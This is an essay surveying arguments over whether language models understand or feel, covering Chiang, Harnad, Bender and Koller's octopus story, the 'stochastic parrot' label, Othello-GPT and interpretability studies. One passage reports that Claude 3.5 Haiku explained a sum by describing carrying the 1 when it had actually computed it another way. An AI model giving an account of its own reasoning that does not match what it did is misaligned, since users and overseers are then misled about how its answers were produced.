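Chatbots that talk about their feelings have made these old questions urgent. The British neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living things and is not a program that could run on other hardware. The American philosopher Ned Block asks whether only "meat machines" can be conscious, that is, whether experience depends on the roles that brain states play or on the biological processes that fill those roles. If the biology matters, an insect may be a better candidate for consciousness than a chatbot, even one that can discuss philosophy.

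In June, the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2026) attacked the AI company Anthropic for being open to the idea that its model Claude might be conscious, in an Atlantic article titled *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*. Boing Boing's article about it, *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, took the comparison in its title from Chiang.

Chiang compares chatbots to fictional characters. If you ask a language model for a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, it will write one, and nobody thinks it has brought either man back to life. Chiang says that if you ask instead for a conversation between a helpful chatbot and a user, the chatbot is as fictional as Caesar, even when a person types the user's lines. This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's "I feel anxious" as testimony. It is less informative about the system that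 writes the lines, because a human author of the first dialogue would not be Caesar either, but she would have to understand a good deal about Rome.

Chiang also argues that consciousness requires desires and emotions, and that these require a body. He says desperation, for instance, is inseparable from a flood of stress hormones such as cortisol. But he would accept a virtual body, which contains no cortisol, only numbers that represent it. If a virtual body is enough, the chemistry can't be essential, so on this point Chiang is closer to the functionalists than to Searle.

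He compares a fluent chatbot to a video of an astronaut orbiting Alpha Centauri. He would think the video was fake, however realistic it looked, unless people had already reached Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Likewise, before he took talk of machine consciousness seriously, he would want to see a program with a body survive as well as a lizard, handle new situations as a mouse does, live in groups as complex as those of wolves and make tools as a chimpanzee does. He thinks people should try to teach it to communicate only after that, perhaps with a board of buttons.

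The comparison is persuasive about deception, because text is much easier to fake than a mind. It is less persuasive as evidence that engineers must produce abilities in the order evolution did, because computers beat the world chess champion long before any robot could look after itself like a lizard. Chiang grants that there may be other routes, but he would demand an enormous amount of evidence for them.

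Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, had suggested that Claude, when talking to someone whose dog had died, might say that it has no personal experiences but does understand. Chiang replies in his essay that Claude doesn't understand, any more than a search engine does when it finds posts by other grieving owners. He is probably right if "understand" means knowing what such a loss feels like, which seems to require having felt something. He thinks moral reasoning also depends on experience, drawing on a lifetime of hurting and helping others and of being hurt and helped by them. But he says that moral reasoning differs in kind from the reasoning used to write code, so his point about grief does not carry over to understanding a sum or a computer program.

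*Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objects that describing a model's calculations cannot show that it has no experiences, because we could describe a brain in equally mechanical terms. This works against arguments from mechanism alone, but not against the claim that a body is necessary. In *Is Atlantic writer Ted Chiang conscious?*, the journalist Mathew Ingram observes that people who deny machine consciousness tend to be far more categorical than those who take it seriously. Anthropic's founders have left open whether Claude is conscious.

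In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad sides with Chiang. He thinks nobody can offer more than a negative argument until someone explains how and why anything feels. He is still as confident that language models do not feel as he is that people and most animals do, and he says this confidence comes from empathy. He admits that empathy is fallible, and recalls that as a boy he kept sweet wrappers and old bus tickets in a drawer because he could not bear to treat them as rubbish. He also says people have no defence against machines that talk, because until now everything that could hold a conversation was human. That is a reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot has a mind, as well as strong feelings that it has none.

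### Could something understand without feeling anything?

Chalmers, Seth and Block are arguing about consciousness, and so is Chiang for most of his essay. Proving that no computer can feel would not prove that no computer can understand, unless understanding requires consciousness. Searle's comparison with milk, Pylyshyn's chips and the enactivists' requirement that something be at stake are more directly about meaning.

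The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case that challenges the link between consciousness and understanding. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you say 12. Suppose your conscious experience was of hearing a question about 10 and 14. You still gave the right answer to the question asked, and you would have used it correctly afterwards. Followers of Wittgenstein conclude that the private experience is irrelevant, since other people teach us language by responding only to what we say and do. The example is far-fetched, but a real case resembles it. Daniel Tammet, who can recite thousands of digits of pi, reports seeing colours that reveal the next digit to him. Unconscious processes in his brain may well produce both the digit and the colour, in which case the experience accompanies the answer without causing it.

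We also say that a dog understands "walk" without first deciding what, if anything, the dog feels when it hears the word. A robot could conceivably have a dog's feelings but understand no language.

Harnad disagrees. He argues that even a robot whose words were properly connected to the world would lack the feeling of understanding. People do have such a feeling, for example when they suddenly see the point of a joke. But students also have it in lectures they haven't followed, and find out when they try to answer a question. So the feeling is not enough for understanding. People who think it is still necessary need to give an argument for that, which Searle said in 1979 he did not know how to do.

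## Can a system learn what words mean from text alone?

Harnad has another argument against language models, which doesn't depend on whether they feel anything. Someone who understands the word "apple" can pick an apple out of a bowl. A model that has learned only from text has had no contact with apples, and it is not obvious what could connect its word to the fruit. Philosophers call the connection between a word and the things it stands for grounding.

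### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990, Harnad set out the problem by imagining that you had to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. You would look up one word, find several others and look those up too. As *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) explains, you would eventually return to words you had already looked up, without having learned a single meaning. An English speaker might decipher the dictionary as a code-breaker would, by guessing that some entries are about food, weather and family. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) recounts the harder version, in which Chinese would be your first language and you would have nothing to base such guesses on.

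The dictionary has meaning for people who know Chinese, but they supply that meaning themselves. Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them. If they mean something only to us, their meaning is "parasitic" on ours, as he put it (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). Searle similarly remarked that a shopping list is about eggs only if somebody reads it that way. But Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Searle was attacking every kind of program, and Harnad only those that work entirely with symbols. Harnad also thought that joining such a program to a neural network could solve the problem.

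His solution requires a direct tie for only some words. If you know what horses and stripes look like, you can learn "zebra" from the description "striped horse". In his blog post *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad says a word is directly grounded for you if you can recognise and handle the things it stands for. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 such words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary, but you cannot learn those first 1,000 from definitions.

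The figure is a formal minimum. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad says that people ground many more words than this, and that children start learning categories before they can talk, by finding out what to do with each kind of thing. Animals learn categories the same way. By this standard, the parrot Alex's word "key" was grounded, since he had played with keys and could name one when he saw it.

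### Adding cameras and limbs

One remedy is to give the computer a body. In 1980 some researchers at Yale suggested to Searle that a computer could understand if it were inside a robot with a camera, and arms and legs that let it do things like hammer nails or eat. This became known as the robot reply.

Searle answered that his critics had already given up strong AI by requiring connections with the outside world as well as a program. He then imagined the man from the Chinese room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives come from the robot's camera, and some that he hands out move its arms, but he knows none of this and still matches symbols by their shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) says that, for Searle, the added sense organs supply "just more Chinese".

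The American philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that a program by itself is not enough for understanding. But he objected that Searle had only described the wrong kind of causal connection between symbols and things. The right kind might be whatever connects our brains to the things we see and touch, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew how to describe it. Searle replied that however you connect the symbol for egg foo yung to the dish, the man will still not know what the symbol means.

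That is true of the man, but nobody claims the connection teaches him anything. The connection runs from the dish through the camera and the symbols to the robot's arm, so his ignorance may matter no more than a single neuron's. Still, Fodor offered only a possibility. A supermarket scanner reliably connects a code with tins of soup, and hardly anyone would say it understands "soup". Until someone explains which connections are the right ones, adding a camera does not prove that a machine understands.

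### The octopus

In 2020 the best-known language models were trained only on text, and some researchers were already writing that these models understood language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that no system could learn meaning from the form of language alone. They use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth.

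Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. The relation consists of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker wants to get across by using *e*. Understanding is getting from *e* to *i*. When you say "Open the window!", your intent concerns a window. Intents can also concern abstract things, such as a bank account or an imaginary world.

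Bender and Koller also recognise a standing meaning, which an expression keeps whenever anyone uses it. A listener works out the standing meaning, then uses what she knows about the situation and the speaker to guess the intent. For example, a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants him to put a hand inside his coat. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, gives another example. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella asks a friend if it is raining, and the friend says yes. She concludes that the friend thinks she should take the umbrella, but the friend denies having said that.

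A language model's training text contains expressions without the intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that a model cannot learn how the two are related, however much text it has. They argue that it can't learn standing meanings either, because these also connect expressions to things outside language.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate desert islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs joined by an underwater cable, which A and B use to send each other messages. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. It notices which words turn up in similar places, and in time it can predict very accurately how B will answer A.

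One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A as if it were B. This works well for small talk, which only has to be friendly and consistent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how B's attempt to build it went. O doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are and could not build the catapult. But B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about similar things, so O sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes that whoever wrote the words meant something by them.

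Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with the things they refer to, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller say A would discover the deception at this point if she survived the attack.

Bender still thinks this explains why chatbots are convincing. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview about the book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she says that when we read, we automatically work out what the writer must have wanted to convey. We can't easily stop doing this when a machine produced the text.

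The story is persuasive partly because O has so little to learn from. It has overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes botany books, building instructions and advice on surviving bear attacks. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference. People always have new things to say, so to answer them without learning meaning, O would have to memorise infinitely many remarks and their answers. But O might instead find general rules for answering remarks it had never met, as a pupil who has learned to add does not memorise every sum. Bender and Koller would then have to show that such rules could never amount to a grasp of meaning.

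### Programs, photographs and children

Bender and Koller describe two simpler tests. In one, a model learns from all the correct Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees a program run. We then ask it what a program will output. In the other, a model learns from English text and, separately, from a huge collection of photographs, but nothing shows it which words go with which pictures. We then show it a photograph and ask how many of the dogs are jumping.

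Bender and Koller agree that both tests are unfair, and say that this is their point, since the training data lacks what the model would need. But they concede that Java code on GitHub could provide partial grounding, because it includes unit tests, short pieces of code that state what result another piece should give. A learner that could recognise these would have some information about what programs do. Ordinary text also contains questions with answers, recipes with results and reports of what happened when somebody tried something. Bender and Koller would reply that a learner must first be able to recognise these for what they are, and that in the Java case its developers have to build that ability in.

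They also cite research suggesting that children do not learn language just by listening. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning babies learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was paying attention to the object with them, but not from someone behind a screen.

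These experiments are good evidence about how children learn, and they undermine the claim that a model learns language just as a child does. They are weaker evidence about what a machine could learn, because a model can train on billions of sentences, far more than any child reads, and doesn't depend on a parent's gaze to learn from them.

### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". In five attempts, GPT-2 gave seven, six, ten and five, and once began a story without giving a number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

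That prediction failed almost immediately. In May 2020, weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, a much larger model also trained only to predict text. Given a few worked examples, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right and about 80% of three-digit ones.

A defender of Bender and Koller can answer that GPT-3 had found a pattern in the form of arithmetic without knowing what the numbers meant. This may be so, but they had treated wrong answers as a sign that the model lacked meaning, because they thought that a sum requires a connection to the world of arithmetic. It is hard to see why wrong answers counted against the model if right ones would not have counted in its favour.

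Bender and Koller discuss translation in a similar way. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any examples of translations. Bender and Koller say that if these programs ever translated as well as ones that learn from examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If we explain every success this way, no performance with text could count against their argument, and it would rest entirely on their definition of meaning.

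Arithmetic is also the hardest case for them, since text can teach how numbers relate to one another. But someone who knows every relation between "coconut" and other words may still not recognise a coconut on the beach.

### What text preserves of the world

People write about the world, so their text carries traces of it. If you had a railway timetable and could read the travel times but not the station names, you could still draw a fairly good map of the network. You would not know which dot was Paris, which way was north or whether your map was a mirror image, but its shape would be roughly right because real distances influenced the timetable. The structured representations of space and time that researchers have found inside language models may have arisen in the same way.

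Bender and Koller could say that the map still is not a map *of* anything for you, since you cannot connect even one dot with a real place. But if a traveller told you the names of three stations, you could work out where all the others were. Similarly, Harnad claims that a small number of grounded words can support all the rest. If he is right, text can supply all but a small, essential part of what there is to learn about words.

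Less may be missing than Bender and Koller's photograph test suggests. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared language models with separate models that had learned only from images. They checked whether items close together in one model were also close together in the other, and found that the agreement grew as the language models improved. In principle, one could use such agreement to match words with pictures even if nobody had ever paired them. But the agreement was slight, reaching at most about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this result was strong or weak.

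### Borrowing reference from other speakers

In Bender and Koller's story, O could not pick out a coconut if someone put one in front of it. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words might still refer to things. They drew on work by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and on other speakers. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because some people in his community could tell the difference. We can also use a name to talk about someone who died long before we were born, even if much of what we believe about that person is false.

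According to Mandelkern and Linzen, a language model learns from words that people have used to talk about elms and coconuts, not from bare shapes like the marks wind leaves in sand, which have no such history. The model's words may therefore refer to the same things those people were talking about, just as names we learn from other people do.

If a word's history of use determines what it refers to, a speaker doesn't have to be able to recognise what it stands for. But history can't be enough by itself. A parrot that repeats its owner's remark about elms also got the word from someone who used it to refer to elms, but the parrot isn't referring to them. Kripke thought that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. If language models cannot have intentions, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, this condition excludes them along with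 the parrot. If a speaker need only be disposed to follow the community's usage and accept correction from experts, a chatbot seems to qualify.

Referring to something also takes less than understanding it. A pupil with almost no idea what quantum fields are can still ask her teacher about them. If Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is right, a model could be like this pupil, able to use a word to refer to something but still needing to learn what the word means.

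### Can training ground a model's words?

Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have grounded internal representations, meaning patterns of activity that are about things in the world. They distinguish five ideas that people call grounding, including a link to the senses and a link to other words. They think the central one is reference, the link between a representation and what it stands for.

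Mollo and Millière hold that a representation comes to be about something in the world through its causal history. A state of a system may come to be about rain if it carries information about rain and the system kept that state because the information was useful. Their best candidates are models that developers have trained further on people's judgements of their replies. These people live in the world and can check whether an answer is true. If training strengthens the patterns that lead to true answers about rain, those patterns may have acquired the function of tracking rain, even though the model has never encountered it. Mollo and Millière also claim that a body and several kinds of input are neither necessary nor sufficient for a representation to be about the world.

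Their theory depends on what the training rewards. People often prefer an answer because it is polite, confident or agreeable, and they can't check everything they read. If training strengthened a pattern because it pleased people, its function would be to please them, not to track rain. The case for the theory is stronger for answers that someone or something has checked against the facts.

Harnad, who says he only skimmed their paper, replies in *Vector Grounding?* that they are not discussing what he meant by grounding. He thinks replacing symbols with lists of numbers does not help, because numbers are symbols too, and a computer can process them without regard to what they mean. For him, a word is grounded only if its user can recognise and handle the thing it stands for, and a text-only model cannot gain this ability from positive feedback on its answers, however much it gets.

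Harnad proposes a stricter version of the Turing test, in which a robot would have to be indistinguishable from a person for a whole lifetime, both in conversation and in what it can do with the things it talks about. He says he would be ready to believe that such a robot meant what it said, although he has also argued that grounding alone would not give it the feeling of understanding.

Mollo and Millière make grounding depend on a system's history, while Harnad makes it depend on what the system can do. Both may matter, but a model trained only on text, without feedback from anyone, does badly by either measure.

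### What blind people know about colour

A reader of Harnad's blog objected that other people's experience grounds a language model indirectly, just as a blind person learns about the visual world from sighted people. Harnad agreed that blind people know a great deal about colour, but said they can learn it from descriptions because they have already grounded many other words through touch, hearing and movement, while a text-only model has no grounded words to start from.

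In 2019 the psychologists Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults who had been blind from birth, and two groups of sighted adults, to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so the blind participants had probably not just memorised descriptions such as "elephants are grey". Their answers suggest they worked out much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lived, for example by giving a bat the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

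In 2021, Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues studied what blind and sighted people know about colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars. They also gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do, and made similar judgements about invented objects.

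Locke thought that someone born blind could have no idea of colour, and he was right if an idea of colour is an image of how it looks. But these participants understood "red" well if understanding it means being able to draw the right conclusions from it and explain why things are red. They could also know that a particular thing was red. Someone who has never seen a stop sign but learns its colour from a reliable friend knows it as well as most people know the boiling point of water.

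Bender objects to comparing language models with blind or deafblind people. She says the comparison dehumanises these people by likening them, because of their disability, to something plainly not human, and she complains that people were still making it in *Nature* in February 2026. She also says, correctly, that it cannot show that language models have inner lives or relationships as people do. The experiments support only the conclusion that a person can understand a good deal about a sense she lacks, not that a system with no senses could do the same.

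### Comparing models with people

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues tested how much of a word's meaning a model can learn from text alone. They asked several language models to rate about 4,400 words that people had rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some ratings covered features with no direct link to the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or familiar a word's meaning is. Others covered how strongly people experience a thing by sight, touch, smell or another sense, and how much they use their hands, mouth or other parts of the body with it.

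The models agreed with people most on features with no direct link to the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on features that concerned movement. Harnad would expect roughly this, since text gives a model no practice in handling anything. But the results do not suggest that the models learned nothing about sensation. The differences would also make sense if people seldom write down what their hands are doing. The models all dated from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

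Some of the models in the study had also learned from images, and these came closer to people's ratings on visual features. This is evidence that images supply information the text lacked. But the models also differed in size and other parts of their training, so images may not explain all of the difference.

### Pictures with captions

An image-text model can link words to pictures, which the octopus could not do. CLIP, a system OpenAI described in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. It turns each image and each piece of text into a list of numbers. During training, it learned to give matching images and text similar lists, and mismatched ones different lists. It could then sort a benchmark's photographs into 1,000 categories using only the category names, and got about 76% right without training on that benchmark's labelled photographs. Given pictures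 of a coconut, a mango and some rope, it might well have picked out the coconut.

Bender and Koller limited their argument to models that learn from form alone. They wrote in 2020 that a system with extra data, such as photographs, might learn meaning to the extent that the data represents what speakers intend. In May 2026 Bender said that image-text models may meet her definition of understanding in an "extremely thin way".

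"Thin" is a reasonable description of a link made from captioned photographs. A picture of a coconut doesn't show how heavy it is or how hard you must hit it to open it, and a caption often reveals little about what its writer wanted. But many people in cold countries also know coconuts only from pictures and descriptions, and we don't usually say that they fail to understand the word. Harnad would point out that, unlike a model trained only on pictures and captions, these people have held other heavy, hard things.

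## Is a language model a "stochastic parrot"?

A year after publishing the octopus story, Bender helped to coin a phrase for its conclusion that became far better known than the story. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned that ever larger language models would repeat the prejudices of the internet, and that people would read meaning into text that nobody had meant. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random, but with some outcomes more probable than others.

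*Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Bender, recounts some of what happened after the "stochastic parrot" paper. Alarm at the paper reportedly led Google to fire two of its authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, though Google said Gebru had resigned. The American Dialect Society chose the phrase as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. By then Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender thinks he was belittling people to make his products look better.

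### A description or a hypothesis?

In an October 2024 interview, Bender said that calling a language model a stochastic parrot is "just a description". When her interviewer objected that chatbots write new sentences, she answered that the word "stochastic" allows for this, since the model parrots things back but not word for word.

If parroting includes writing sentences that nobody has written before, a new sentence is not evidence against parroting. The label "stochastic parrot" also follows from Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning, so anyone who accepts that argument will apply the label to a text-only model however well the model performs.

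But *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also makes claims that experiments could contradict. One is that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Another is that careful changes to the questions in language tests show that language models do well on them without understanding. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao made such a change in 2019, to a test of BERT, a language model from Google. BERT had to choose which of two statements connected a reason to a conclusion, and it was right 77% of the time, almost as often as untrained people. Niven and Kao noticed that words such as "not" turned up more often in the right answers. When they rebalanced the questions so that these words were equally common in right and wrong answers, BERT did no better than chance.

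That was strong evidence about BERT on one task, but similar tricks might explain all of a language model's success. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) call this the strong version of the stochastic parrot hypothesis. It holds that everything a model does can be explained by surface statistics, such as which words follow which, which words tend to occur near each other, and which sentence patterns are common. Bender can defend her description without believing this, but many people who use the phrase "stochastic parrot" seem to have something like it in mind. Since the hypothesis covers all of a model's behaviour, one clear exception is enough to refute it.

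### The board inside Othello-GPT

An early exception came from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". It had the same design as a language model and was trained only to predict the next move. The researchers gave it neither the rules nor a description of the board.

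After training on some 20 million games of random legal moves, Othello-GPT predicted an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. It could not have done this by memorising games, because there are far too many possible ones. To make sure, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on those games was still only about 0.02%.

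They next looked for an internal representation of the board. They trained a second, much smaller network to predict from Othello-GPT's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong about fewer than 2% of the squares, compared with roughly a quarter when it used the activity of an untrained network instead.

The last step was the most important, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Li and colleagues altered the network's activity so that one disc appeared to have the other colour. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This worked even for arrangements that no real game could produce, for which there can be no statistics about which moves usually follow.

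Othello-GPT therefore built a simple model of the game its data came from. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the list of moves in Othello completely determines the board, whereas a novel or a news report leaves out most of what is going on. Bender could also say that the network had learned the structure of the board without knowing that the squares are squares or that anybody is playing a game.

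### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers have since looked inside models that people use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", parts that become active for something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, then checked the result by strengthening or weakening the same features in the real model.

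One of their examples was the sum 36 + 59. The model might simply have stored the answer, since the sum probably appears somewhere in its training text. Or it might have carried the 1, as children learn to do at school. In fact it did neither:

1. Some features work out roughly how big the answer is. They respond to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and indicate that the total is somewhere near 92.
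2. Other features deal only with the last digits. They respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and indicate that the total ends in 5.
3. The two results together give 95.

When asked how it had got 95, the model answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. A teacher would explain the sum this way, but the model hadn't calculated it this way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. So the model did calculate the answer, but its explanation was much closer to parroting.

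The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that did not look like sums, such as a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is hard to explain by surface statistics, because "36 + 59" and a list of references in a paper on plastics both involve the addition but have hardly any words in common.

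The model also combined separate facts. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answered "Austin". The question does not mention Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas in the steps between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Someone could still object that the model had merely stored two associations, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but a person who has never been to Texas would answer in more or less the same way.

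A language model that writes one word at a time can still plan words in advance. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model started the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The researchers report that they had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

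These examples show what sometimes happens in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned rhymes in about half of the poems. The examples they published are the successes, and they work for the company that sells the model. Still, a reader who suspects that they labelled the features to fit their hopes has to explain why changing the "Texas" features produced the capital of California rather than some other wrong answer.

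### Instructions that go against the statistics

Looking inside a model is slow, but researchers can also test the strong hypothesis by studying its behavior. Zimmerman and colleagues, who published their first results in September 2026, gave models descriptions of invented languages whose rules go against the patterns of ordinary text, with no examples to copy. A model that only followed familiar patterns should get these tasks wrong, while one that used the content of the instructions could get them right. They ran each task 50 times on each of four models (GPT-4o, Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama-3) and tested Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning.

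One group of tasks gave the model a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One version of the instructions said that these pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. Another version included the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. If a model merely tends to repeat whatever is in front of it, the rare pairs should turn up about equally often in both stories. They made up 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story in the new language, 0.2% in its ordinary English stories, and zero when there was no list. So the list had a small effect on the English stories, but the instructions about how to use it mattered most.

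Another task required the models to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb. They tended to add one close in meaning to the main verb, as paired verbs usually are in English. When the models were told to use an unrelated verb, the two verbs in a pair became less alike in every model, but the models marked fewer of the added verbs correctly.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In one task, the first system used the ending "-qw" for the past, "-jx" for the present and "-kz" for the future. The second used "-jx" for the past, "-kz" for the present and "-qw" for the future, so a model that copied "-qw" would change the past tense to the future. The models had to follow about 15 such rules at once, and all the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did.

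A second translation had about 17 rules and required an answer made up mostly of numbers and punctuation marks, with none of the characters used in the question. Most of the models did much worse on this one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning typically scored 0.65 and occasionally got the answer exactly right. GPT-4o typically scored 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 scored zero.

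Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their tasks and found only one, in unrelated passages. This makes it very unlikely that the models had seen the answers before, although the researchers could not search everything that GPT-4o learned from. Their report is preliminary, and because of a copying mistake they did not vary the wording of one set of instructions as planned. The experiment also probably understates what current models can do, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025.

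A defender of the strong hypothesis could answer that the training text contains grammar books and puzzles, and that the models learned from it to follow unusual rules as one more pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues agree that we can describe everything here as pattern matching if we count any kind of pattern. But if "change each ending according to the rule you have just read" is a pattern, then a person who understands the rule is matching a pattern too. Someone who says that models only match patterns would then no longer be saying what models lack.

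I think the fair conclusion is narrower than the paper's title.

The experiment refutes the claim that surface statistics explain everything a model does. It does not test Bender's description, which concerns what a model's words are connected to, because the experiment's language of invented endings is not connected to anything.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

Even if a model isn't a stochastic parrot in the strong sense, it can understand much less than it appears to. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why exams work for people. No exam can cover every use of a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a couple of questions will expose the mistake.

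Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each possible example 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only if their interpretation is *f*\*. If machines can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, a machine could answer every keystone question correctly even though its *f* differs from *f*\*. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

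"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use the concepts they could define. The models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. When they had to say whether something was an example of a concept they had defined, they were wrong about 27% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example, and also when they had to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then wrote lines that did not. When asked, it said that its lines did not rhyme.

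This looks like parroting, by both Rand's standard and the ordinary one. But the comparison with people is weaker than Mancoridis and colleagues suggest. They assume that anyone who can define a concept clearly can also use it, but they didn't test people on the same tasks. Pupils often recite the definition of a metaphor correctly and then mistake a simile for one. Rhyme is also an unfair example, because a text-only model has never heard a word, though that doesn't explain the failures in game theory.

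In another test, which did not depend on the comparison with people, the researchers asked a model for an example of a concept, or for something that was not an example, and then separately asked the same model whether its answer was one. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, which reasons step by step before it answers, did so in under 2%. But o3-mini still went wrong about a third of the time when the models wrote related questions and graded their own answers, so its low figure on the first test doesn't show that the problem is disappearing. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures don't describe the models of late 2026.

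*TempoBench* (2025) reports a similar gap between following a process and understanding it. Leading models worked through a process step by step with 75% to 96% accuracy, but did much worse when they had to name only the conditions that had caused a result. Without extended reasoning, models from DeepSeek and Anthropic's Haiku line named about 94% of the real causes, but roughly half of the conditions they named were not causes. With extended reasoning, models named fewer irrelevant conditions but missed about half of the real causes.

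### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Two of the potemkin study's researchers, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan, also worked on a 2025 experiment about planetary orbits. Kepler found rules that describe how the planets move, which let us predict where Mars will be next year. Newton later found the law of gravity, which explains those rules and also applies to cannonballs and tides. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like Kepler's rules, something like Newton's law, or neither.

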